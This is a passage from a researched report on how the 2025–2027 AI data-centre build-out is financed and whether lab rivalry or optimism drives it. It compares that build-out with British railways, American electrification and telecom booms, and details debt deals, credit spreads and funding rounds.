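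These explanations are hard to separate from a race. The biggest customers for new capacity include OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, for example, has agreed to supply two gigawatts to OpenAI and five to Anthropic. To Amazon this is ordinary customer demand, but the labs may be ordering so much because they fear each other. If so, the cloud companies are building capacity for a race between the labs, even if they aren't racing each other.

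### What the spending implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer companies' beliefs from their spending, assuming that managers expect their investments at least to break even. They estimate that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

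The calculation starts in 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. If equipment lasts four years, its owners replace a quarter of it each year, so $155 billion of replacements implies that they owned about $620 billion of equipment. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of g, they buy enough to own g × $620 billion and then replace a quarter of the larger stock every year. Their total spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is:

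620 × [0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × g]

The first term is the cost of replacing old equipment in the first year, the second is the cost of the expansion, and the third is the cost of replacements in the other three years. Setting the total equal to $2,452 billion gives g = 2.69. Much of that total is still a forecast, including $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance.

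The formula omits the return that investors require because it cancels out as long as it stays constant. If investors have begun to require a higher return, companies must expect an even larger rise in productivity.

A 2.7-fold increase would add about 5 percent to American GDP by 2030. According to Dubach, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. If managers believe their investments will pay off, they are much more optimistic than he is. Wachter and Wachter also consider jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, giving each a 50 percent chance. One more jump would raise the GDP gain to about 20 percent, and two to 58 percent. The 50 percent figure represents maximum uncertainty, so it is not evidence of what companies expect.

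In their model, if no further jump occurs, yearly spending eventually settles at about $441 billion, 60 percent below the 2027 estimate, because companies have finished expanding and are only replacing old machines. A large fall in spending would therefore not prove that they had been wrong about AI, although it would still hurt chip makers and anyone who had lent money on the assumption of continued growth.

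Wachter and Wachter stress that their estimate measures what managers believe, which may be wrong. They compare the possible mistake to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. They also note that a race could inflate the estimate, because the market shares the five companies are building for may add up to more than 100 percent. If they added up to 150 percent, only two-thirds of the planned equipment would be justified, and the implied rise in productivity would fall from 2.7 times to 1.8 times.

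To address this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor.

| Company | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 6.1 times |

These figures do not rule out a race. The weighted average is automatically 2.7 because the calculation applies the same formula to parts of the same total. A company that expected to take its rivals' customers would also buy more equipment, even if it didn't expect AI to become more productive. Oracle's figure of 6.1 could equally reflect unusually high expectations for AI or a small cloud company's plan to become a large one.

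The estimate could also be too low. Cautious managers may invest less than their beliefs justify, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The 2.7 figure is best read as a rough measure of how much has to go right, and it provides little evidence about whether optimism or rivalry is driving the spending.

### How to tell a race from optimism

An optimistic company would build even if it had no competitors, while a company in a race would rather hold back if its rivals did too. The most direct way to tell them apart would be to offer all the companies a binding limit on spending. Optimists would refuse it, but both companies in the first version of the game would accept, since each would gain 90. Nobody has run this test, and competition law would probably prevent the companies from arranging such a limit themselves.

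In Kuhle's model of people competing through education, some of the reward comes from being more productive and some from beating others to monopoly profits. If the two parts are equal, the last dollar each person spends returns a dollar to that person but only 50 cents to the group. A lab's internal forecasts would show the same pattern if much of its expected growth came from customers it planned to take from other labs.

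Strong demand would lead all the companies to spend more at the same time even without a race, so matching increases in spending don't prove that they are racing. A race could also exist without any visible reaction to a rival's plans, because in the first version of the game each company builds regardless of what the other does.

Rivals' share prices could help show why a company is spending more. If Alphabet raises its spending because demand for AI is strong, Amazon and Microsoft should benefit too, and their shares should rise. Their shares should fall if Alphabet is building to take their customers. Alphabet's own shares fell more than 6 percent the day after it raised its 2026 spending forecast in July. That suggests investors doubted the return, but it doesn't show whether they thought Alphabet was overoptimistic or spending too much to keep up with rivals.

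As long as nearly every chip is in use, a company building to serve customers looks the same from outside as one building to stay ahead or discourage rivals. The best practical test will come when compute is no longer scarce. The first company should cut its orders once chips sit idle, while the second may keep building.

For now, demand explains much of the cloud companies' spending, and fear of falling behind is a plausible reason for them to accept thinner returns than they otherwise would. How much each motive drives spending affects what would happen if AI revenue disappointed. Companies that were spending because they expected strong demand would lower their forecasts and cut back on their own, while companies trying to keep up with rivals might keep spending until financing became too expensive for at least one of them.

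## What happened in earlier infrastructure booms?

British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, but railway companies spent more on construction in 1847 than in any earlier year. American electric utilities in the 1920s and American telecom companies in the late 1990s also raised enormous sums to build networks, and many of their investors lost heavily. In all three booms the technology worked and people wanted it, so they are a good guide to how companies behave when a valuable technology earns investors less than they hoped.

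### How big is AI next to earlier booms?

In the September 2026 draft of his Brookings paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI investment will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. He compares this with earlier American booms, though his figures for those booms changed between the March and September drafts.

| Boom | Yearly average, March draft | Yearly average, September draft | Highest single year |
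|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (mostly projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% | Not yet known |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 6.0% (1870) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | Below 2.24% | — |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | A little over 1% | 2.0% (1964) |
| Telecom and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% | 1.2% (2000) |

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* gives the September averages for railways and telecom. *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026) gives the highway figure and reports that railways were the second most expensive boom after AI. The single-year figures come from *Just how much are we spending on AI?* by the investor Tunguz.

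Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are all averages, though some accounts treat them as peaks. A Columbia Business School article on the March draft says AI's 2.8 percent is larger than "the railroad boom at its peak", but the 2.4 percent figure for railroads is an average over 25 years. Tunguz's peak figure for railroads is more than twice that average.

Other accounts give different averages. In *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, Brown (2026) quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying AI is 50 percent larger than the railway boom, while the September averages make it 62 percent larger. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, gives 3.22 percent and $9 trillion for AI. AI is still the largest boom by any of these figures.

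Differences in what each figure includes matter more. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the historical figures he assembled were not all measured the same way, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His AI figure includes chips, which together with other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Without that equipment, AI spending would average only about 1.2 percent of GDP. If chips are equivalent to locomotives and should also be left out, the railway boom was larger.

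Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that hyperscalers' capital spending reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in 2025, already above the telecom peak. Analysts expect about 3 percent in each year from 2027 to 2029, half of Tunguz's figure for the railway peak. These percentages slightly overstate spending within the United States, because some of the money goes to data centres abroad.

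Britain's railway boom in the 1840s, which these comparisons leave out, was larger still. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) puts British railway investment at about £44 million in 1847. Elsewhere, he puts the economy's annual output in that period at £460 million to £600 million, so railways took between 7 and 10 percent of it. He equates total investment during the mania with about $4 trillion in the American economy of 2009. Over roughly five years, that is between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year, well above the projection for AI.

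### Three booms on the same points

| | British railways, 1840s | American electrification, about 1905–1932 | American telecom, 1996–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy | 7–10% in 1847 | 1.1% a year on average to 1925 | 1.2% in 2000 |
| Source of money | Individual shareholders | Bonds and shares, often sold by holding companies | Bonds, bank loans and credit from equipment makers |
| Forecast | Yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile on new lines | Steady growth in electricity use | Internet traffic doubling every 100 days |
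| What arrived | £1,000–1,500 a mile | Growth until 1929, then a moderate fall | Traffic roughly doubling every year |
| What triggered the turn | Higher interest rates in 1845, then the financial crisis of 1847 | The crash of 1929, then banks refusing more credit | Falling share prices in 2000, then lenders withdrawing |
| Who failed | Weak new lines and many shareholders | Holding companies such as Middle West Utilities | 23 companies, including WorldCom |
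| Who got the assets | Larger railways | Local utilities under public regulation | Larger telecom companies and bargain hunters |

Promoters of British railways told investors that construction would cost about £20,000 a mile. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) finds that construction usually cost 50 to 100 percent more, while revenue fell well short. A railway expected to bring in £10 a year for every £100 of construction therefore brought in between £2.50 and £5, before the cost of running trains.

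The East Anglian Railway did even worse. Its promoters planned to build 87 miles of line for £764,400, but the company spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles. Revenue was still only £687 a mile in 1855, against a forecast of £1,070.

Yet the industry as a whole was growing fast. Odlyzko's figures for mileage and revenue per mile imply that total revenue rose 56 percent, from £8.8 million in 1845 to £13.8 million in 1850. Mileage rose 161 percent over the same years, so revenue per mile fell 40 percent. Rapid growth in AI revenue would likewise do little to reassure investors if spending grew faster.

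Odlyzko argues that railway investors in the 1840s ignored trustworthy measures of traffic, which showed there would not be enough demand, partly because of what had happened a decade earlier. A railway mania in the 1830s, about half the size, had looked like a failure when share prices collapsed, but the projects it started later succeeded. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the earlier mania wildly speculative and also profitable. People who warned investors in the 1840s were repeating arguments that had recently turned out wrong.

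The telecom forecasts were further off. Managers at UUNET, WorldCom's internet business, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic actually came closer to doubling every year, which gives eightfold growth over the same period. Better equipment also let each strand of fibre carry far more data, so even the traffic that did arrive required less new fibre than companies had planned. By the time of the crash, telecom companies owed about $1 trillion, some of it to equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent customers the money to buy their products. Nvidia's investments in some of its own customers are a similar arrangement.

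Electrification was unusual because most of the expected demand arrived. The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third to two-thirds during the 1920s, and electricity use fell less than industrial output in the Depression. The main weakness was the debt that holding companies stacked on top of the power companies they owned.

Suppose a power company earns $8 million a year and owes $5 million of it to its bondholders and preferred shareholders. The remaining $3 million goes to a holding company, which owes $2 million to its lenders and keeps $1 million. If the power company's earnings fall by one-eighth, to $7 million, the holding company has nothing left after paying its lenders. Real holding company structures often had several more layers.

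Samuel Insull's Middle West Utilities supplied electricity in about 30 states. In 1930, Insull borrowed against his companies' shares to buy out another investor, Cyrus Eaton. When the shares fell, the banks refused more credit, and Middle West went into receivership in 1932, though its power stations kept running. The danger came from the borrowing and would not have shown up in demand for electricity.

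### Duplicate networks and larger risks

Competition led British railways and American telecom companies to overbuild. Parliament approved British lines without a national plan, and Odlyzko cites the economist Mark Casson's argument that a better-designed system could have been more efficient. Established, profitable railways joined the expansion by building branches and buying other lines. An established company that stayed out risked letting a rival into its territory, so it had reason to build first, although some managers probably just shared the general optimism.

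In the United States, several telecom companies laid fibre along the same routes between cities. Digging a trench was expensive but adding extra fibre to it was cheap, so each company laid far more than it needed. Much of the fibre carried no traffic for years.

Electric companies also began by duplicating each other. Six electric lighting companies formed in New York in 1887 alone. But mergers and state regulation later gave most utilities a local monopoly, and by the 1920s companies competed mainly to buy existing utilities. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the private electric industry. This suggests that duplication depends both on whether rivals can enter a market and on how expensive the network is. AI companies have no exclusive territories, so in this respect they look more like the railways and telecom companies. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the usual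 result, according to Brown: "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply."

There is some evidence that companies took larger risks as returns fell, but the risks were mostly financial. WorldCom began recording ordinary operating costs as investment when its growth slowed, and its false accounting eventually totaled about $11 billion. Qwest and Global Crossing swapped network capacity with other carriers and booked revenue from the swaps.

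Some railways used a subtler method to hide poor returns. Odlyzko describes a typical case, in which a company has 250 miles of line in service but pays dividends only on the capital for 150 miles, because shareholders in an unfinished branch receive none until the whole branch opens. If every mile costs and earns the same, the dividend looks two-thirds higher than it should. He argues that such tricks hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

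These cases support part of the risk-shifting hypothesis, because managers under pressure hid losses and borrowed more to avoid admitting failure. The cases are much weaker evidence on whether an AI lab short of money would build a more dangerous product or test it less.

### What happened after confidence turned

Railway construction continued for years after investors turned against it, as Odlyzko's figures show.

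| Year | Miles Parliament authorised | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

By the end of 1849, an index of railway shares had fallen 64 percent from its 1845 level. Companies still invested more in 1850 than in any year before 1845, even though Parliament authorised almost nothing new. Odlyzko argues that companies had already spent so much on the lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them.

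Suppose a mile of railway costs £35,000, the company has already spent £25,000, and the finished line will earn a profit of £600 a year. That is a return of 1.7 percent on the total cost but 6 percent on the £10,000 still to be spent, which can justify finishing the line. Shareholders also had little choice about paying, because they had usually put down only a deposit on each share and owed the rest in instalments whenever the company asked for it. Companies did drop many lines they had not started, and never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised.

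Telecom spending fell much sooner than railway spending had. It peaked in 2000, the year share prices began to fall, and then collapsed. One likely reason is that telecom companies depended on new borrowing, which lenders could refuse, while the railways could demand money their shareholders had already promised.

The technology kept spreading in all three cases. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) reports that Britain had another railway mania in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the one in the 1840s. Its promoters raised the money through new and opaque financial arrangements. In electricity, the US government took over some of the building. The Bush Center's *Connecting and opening up the nation through infrastructure investment* notes that the government completed 16 dams along the Tennessee River between 1933 and 1944. In 1936, Congress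 passed a law to bring power to rural areas. Google later bought unused fibre for its own network.

In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner whether bubbles are a good way to pay for infrastructure, and they had reservations. A country can end up with useful railways and still have wasted a great deal of money on badly planned ones. Networks can also become obsolete. EconoFact gives the example of canals that Americans built in the early 1800s, many of which were superseded by railways.

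Competition declined as networks came under fewer owners. The East Anglian railway became part of the Great Eastern Railway in 1862, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006. After the American railway crash of 1873, bankers reorganised and merged failed lines. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. In each case, the survivors could buy a working network for less than it had cost to build.

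### How far does the analogy hold?

Chips lose their value much sooner than track or fibre, so a buyer who waited several years after an AI crash would get mostly buildings and power connections. A glut of compute should also clear faster. If demand stayed at half of capacity, nobody bought replacements, and a fifth of the original chips went out of use every year, the surplus would disappear in two and a half years. The same surplus of fibre, which lasts 25 years, would take more than twelve years to clear.

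A railway that stopped building in 1850 still had its lines in 1860, but if AI companies stopped building, the supply of compute would start to shrink within a few years. A long funding shortage would therefore damage AI development more than a similar shortage damaged rail travel.

The source of the money also differs. Almost all the British railway money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. In Fortune (2026), the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed compares AI with the American railway boom before 1873 but notes that only a few companies now do the spending. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that the major AI companies paid for nearly all of this spending from their own earnings until late 2025.

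A profitable existing business protects shareholders less than it seems to. The established British railways had profitable old lines, and revenue on those lines held up and even seems to have grown, but the companies' overall profits plunged because they also had to support the new lines. At the end of 1849, shares in the London and North Western, one of the strongest companies, were about 55 percent below their peak. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland had fallen 83 percent, from £120 to £20. Alphabet could similarly survive an AI slump and still lose its shareholders a lot of money, and its other profits might even prolong the overbuilding.

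The biggest difference between the railway and AI booms is that AI labs expect their product to speed up its own development, which railway companies did not. If the labs are right, a small lead could grow, and a lab would have much more reason than a railway did to keep spending through a period of poor returns. The expectation also makes optimistic forecasts harder to refute. A sceptic in 1845 could count the passengers on existing routes, but an AI investor can reply that the next model will do work that no customer is paying for yet. That may be correct, so the railway losses are poor evidence that AI revenue will disappoint.

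The history is more useful for judging what would happen if AI revenue disappointed. Fast growth would not save companies that had built even faster, and their assets would probably pass to fewer, stronger owners. It is harder to say how soon spending would fall. Companies would have good reason to finish half-built data centres, as the railways finished their lines, but they could leave some without new chips, which are the larger part of the cost. Companies with long contracts or large profits might keep spending for years, while those that needed new loans could stop almost as suddenly as the telecom companies did.

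## Who is paying for the build-out, and is the money running short?

The largest AI companies now borrow heavily to pay for data centres instead of relying on their own earnings. Companies took on $466 billion of AI-related debt in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the $216 billion they borrowed in all of 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported in Gao's (高) *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. As telecom companies found in 2000, a company that needs new loans cannot ignore nervous investors for a while the way a self-funded company can.

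### From cash to borrowed money

In 2025, Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' new computing capacity would cost between 2025 and 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the bank expected about $800 billion to come from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers, and only about $200 billion from corporate bonds. Bonds have turned out to be far more important than the bank expected, with Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX selling about $254 billion worth in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

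Private credit has still grown quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had risen from almost nothing to over $200 billion by the start of 2026. The funds charged these companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, about the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with high AI share prices and conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

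Both groups could also be right, because a small chance of enormous profits makes a share more valuable but doesn't benefit a lender, who gets back only the loan and interest. The loans in this sample averaged $169 million and went to a broad group of AI, data and cloud companies, so they are poor evidence about the risk of lending to a frontier lab.

Suppliers also provide money, as Nvidia did when it invested in OpenAI, or use their own credit to help customers borrow. *美联储重磅报告* (Fan [樊], 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, reports that chip designers often guarantee the future value of a customer's chips so that lenders will accept them as collateral. If AI demand fell, a chip designer would have to pay out on these guarantees just as its own sales were shrinking.

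The same Federal Reserve report counted more than $3 trillion of promises that seven large technology companies do not record as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) breaks this down into more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the capacity. The companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Adding the two would exaggerate the burden, because the $3 trillion includes payments due many years from now and some guarantees that may never cost anything. But these promises would make it hard for the companies to cut costs quickly if AI revenue fell short.

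### Who pays if Meta leaves its data centre?

Meta's Hyperion project shows how a company can build with debt that does not appear in its own accounts. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta began as the sole owner of the project, a campus of about 2 gigawatts that will cost about $30 billion. It then sold 80 percent to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint company, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from investors in October 2025. Judging by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a typical campus, the $30 billion covers buildings and power but not chips and other computing equipment, which would cost roughly another $56 billion.

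Meta, the only tenant, will rent the campus under five four-year leases starting in 2029, and Beignet will use the rent to repay its lenders by 2049. Meta can leave at the end of any lease. If it does, Beignet will put the campus up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price falls below an agreed minimum. Bankers call this promise a residual value guarantee.

Using invented dollar amounts, suppose Beignet still owes $20 billion when the first lease ends in 2033 and the guaranteed minimum is also $20 billion.

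| What happens in 2033 | Meta pays | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews the lease | Four more years of rent | Their scheduled payments | Any rent left over |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $25 billion | Nothing | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $12 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Meta leaves, the campus sells for $12 billion and Meta cannot pay | Nothing | $12 billion | Nothing |

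The lenders lose money only if Meta fails to keep its promise. Meta therefore bears most of the risk of a fall in demand, although it owns only a fifth of the campus. The deal shifts less risk away from Meta than the complicated ownership suggests. Lenders are more exposed when the tenant is a neocloud or a lab with no strong company behind it.

Meta pays extra interest to keep the debt out of its accounts. Beignet's bonds yield 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over their life. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because heavy borrowing could hurt its credit rating and share price. Even so, at the end of October 2026 the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit from stable to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about its spending plans, according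 to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026).

### The tightening of autumn 2026

Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, none of it in the US investment-grade bond market, which companies with good credit ratings use.

Morgan Stanley, which compiled these figures, called the fall a pause and predicted a recovery in the fourth quarter. Its analysts argued that companies had borrowed heavily earlier in the year, and that permits, power supply and political opposition were delaying new data centres. Interest rates had also risen sharply, forcing some developers to renegotiate their deals.

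The following two months mostly support the bank's view. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) implies about $133 billion of new borrowing in October and November, if its total counts the same kinds of debt as the earlier total. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that corporate bond sales as a whole had broken their pandemic-era record by late October. September's fall is therefore weak evidence that money was running out.

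The rates lenders demand from weaker companies are stronger evidence of a squeeze. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent. The yield had reached about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), which cites Reuters. It was above 16 percent in early November, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026), which cites CNBC. Rising interest rates explain only a little of this increase, because the average yield on low-rated bonds was 8.41 percent in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

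CoreWeave still pays the original interest on bonds it has already sold. The higher yield means that those bonds have fallen to roughly 77 cents for each dollar CoreWeave must repay, and that CoreWeave would have to offer investors about 16 percent on similar new bonds. Borrowing $10 billion at that rate would cost about $630 million a year more than it would have in June.

In June, the developer Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7 percent interest to build a data centre for CoreWeave, compared with 10 percent the previous November. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, treats this as a fall in CoreWeave's own costs, but CoreWeave was the tenant and had to offer a higher interest rate on its own bonds that month.

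CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity through 2027, so a lack of customers cannot easily explain the rise. Lenders may doubt that it can finish its data centres on time or find customers at today's prices once its contracts end. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" but that capital was scarce.

Oracle has had trouble as well. In July, S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Wu (吳, 2026) reports in *AI債務市場急凍* that in September traders quoted a loan of about $18 billion for an Oracle data centre project in New Mexico at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. If the banks that made the loan had sold all of it at 90 cents, they would have lost about $1.8 billion. Wu attributes the discount to construction delays, Oracle's growing debt and doubts about the project's power supply.

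Lenders can also reach limits on how much they lend to one sector. Technology companies' borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6 percent of investment-grade bond sales outside the financial sector in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. A bank or fund that wants a varied portfolio may refuse another AI loan even if it expects the borrower to repay. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector.

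Meta responded by raising money early. It announced plans to sell $95 billion of new shares, about two-thirds of its forecast capital spending for 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues had argued in January that selling shares was an unattractive way to fund data centres, because AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes.

Meta had enough money for its current needs, but a committee that reviewed the plan wanted to act "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market", according to a filing that Ma quotes. If other companies reason the same way, they will all raise money sooner and help cause the shortage they fear. A tighter market could therefore speed up fundraising before it slows spending.

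### OpenAI's funding round and Anthropic's share offering

OpenAI had less success. It set out to raise about $30 billion but cut its target to $20 billion at the end of October, as the Financial Times first reported. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in commitments, according to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Investors were considering a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy individuals and families, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

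Less than three weeks later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Fortune reports that the price fell below $83 within a week, before later rising.

Investors clearly had money for a frontier lab in November, since Anthropic sold more than seven times as much stock as OpenAI had managed to sell. The two sales are not perfectly comparable, because buyers of listed shares can usually resell them easily, while investors in a private company may have to wait years.

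OpenAI was also asking a higher price relative to its revenue. Its target valuation was about 25 times annualized revenue, while the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or less than 19 times. OpenAI was losing much more money than Anthropic, and its revenue had stopped growing. Investors might have turned it down at that price even if capital had been plentiful.

OpenAI has since lowered its target valuation as well, but it was still struggling to close the round in early December, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). So either the reduction was too small or investors have concerns that a lower price does not resolve.

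### How much money will companies need in 2027?

Forecasts of capital spending in 2027 range from about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, partly because they cover different companies.

| Forecast | Companies included | Capital spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | $1.09 trillion |
| Average of analysts, according to Morgan Stanley | The same five and SpaceX | $1.0–1.1 trillion |
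| Morgan Stanley | The same five and SpaceX | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce, a market research firm | Nine companies | $1.5 trillion |

TrendForce forecasts the highest total but is not necessarily the most optimistic, because it includes three more companies than Morgan Stanley does. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, spending by the five largest companies would roughly double in 2026 and then grow about 44 percent in 2027.

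Morgan Stanley expected third-quarter results to push other analysts' spending forecasts higher, but several large companies reported spending or gave forecasts below what analysts had expected. Alphabet plans a significant increase in 2027, however, and in early November the largest companies' total spending was still expected to exceed $1 trillion. Their spending plans are still growing but no longer consistently exceed expectations.

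How much of this the companies must raise from outside depends on their free cash flow. Alphabet's operations produced about $165 billion of cash in 2025, and it plans to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. Its cash from operations must grow about 21 percent in 2026 to keep free cash flow above zero, and would have to grow again in 2027 to cover a larger budget.

Morgan Stanley's spending forecast is $300 billion to $400 billion above the average. If it is right about spending and other analysts are right about the companies' cash from operations, free cash flow in 2027 will be lower than those analysts expect by that amount. The shortfall would be larger than the $254 billion of bonds the six companies sold in the first nine months of 2026. The companies could cover it by running down their savings, borrowing more or selling shares, but if they borrowed or sold shares,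 they would be competing with OpenAI and the neoclouds for the same investors.

Morgan Stanley's analysts think the strongest companies can manage this. They argue that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are largely insensitive to higher interest rates because they expect high returns on their investments and have little debt for their size. Those returns depend on the revenue gap closing. Low debt is more reassuring to a lender, because it would last for a while even if AI revenue disappointed.

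### Epoch AI's case that money is available

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to build $50 billion of computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since agreed to provide for the plan. Much of this debt was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so lenders were betting on growth that had not happened yet.

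The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, then uses Anthropic's payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

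| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The A lenders get their money back before the B lenders receive anything. Suppose the company owes $20 billion to the A lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders, and the chips sell for $8 billion. The A lenders would receive the $8 billion, Broadcom would pay them the other $12 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing.

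Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference between the A2 and B rates as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to lenders, because the A2 lenders also benefit from being paid first. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. The B loans show that some investors would lend against Anthropic's own promise to pay and the value of the chips.

The data centre buildings have similar backing. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, which will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders still charge 7.75 percent interest. Epoch AI suspects this is because they worry about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support.

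These arrangements show that a lab can get chips without having the cash to buy them. They are weaker evidence that finance will remain available as the sums grow, because Broadcom's credit supports 87 percent of the chip debt. The lenders and Broadcom hope to use the same model for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. If each gigawatt needed $30 billion of support, suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI.

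Anthropic was also a favorable test case, because its annualized revenue grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the loans soon looked safe. A lab whose revenue stalled after it signed similar leases would be a harder test, and OpenAI may now provide one.

### Who faces a limit now?

Epoch AI's conclusion has held up for Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic has far more money available after its offering than it had in August. Amazon sold £4.25 billion of sterling bonds in September, when no AI company was selling investment-grade bonds in the United States, and Microsoft had raised $25 billion of debt by early November. Bank of America's analysts also judged in late October that capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects that suppliers guarantee.

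Meta can raise very large sums, but doing so has begun to dilute its shareholders and weaken its credit outlook. It could keep spending at this rate for some time, limited by how much dilution and debt its shareholders will accept.

High interest rates limit which projects CoreWeave can fund with ordinary bonds. The company in the earlier example of a small data centre could repay its debt at 7 percent interest but not at 15 percent, and CoreWeave's bonds now yield more than that. CoreWeave may be able to borrow more cheaply against contracts with financially strong customers. It could then keep building for those customers, but building in the hope of finding new ones would be much harder.

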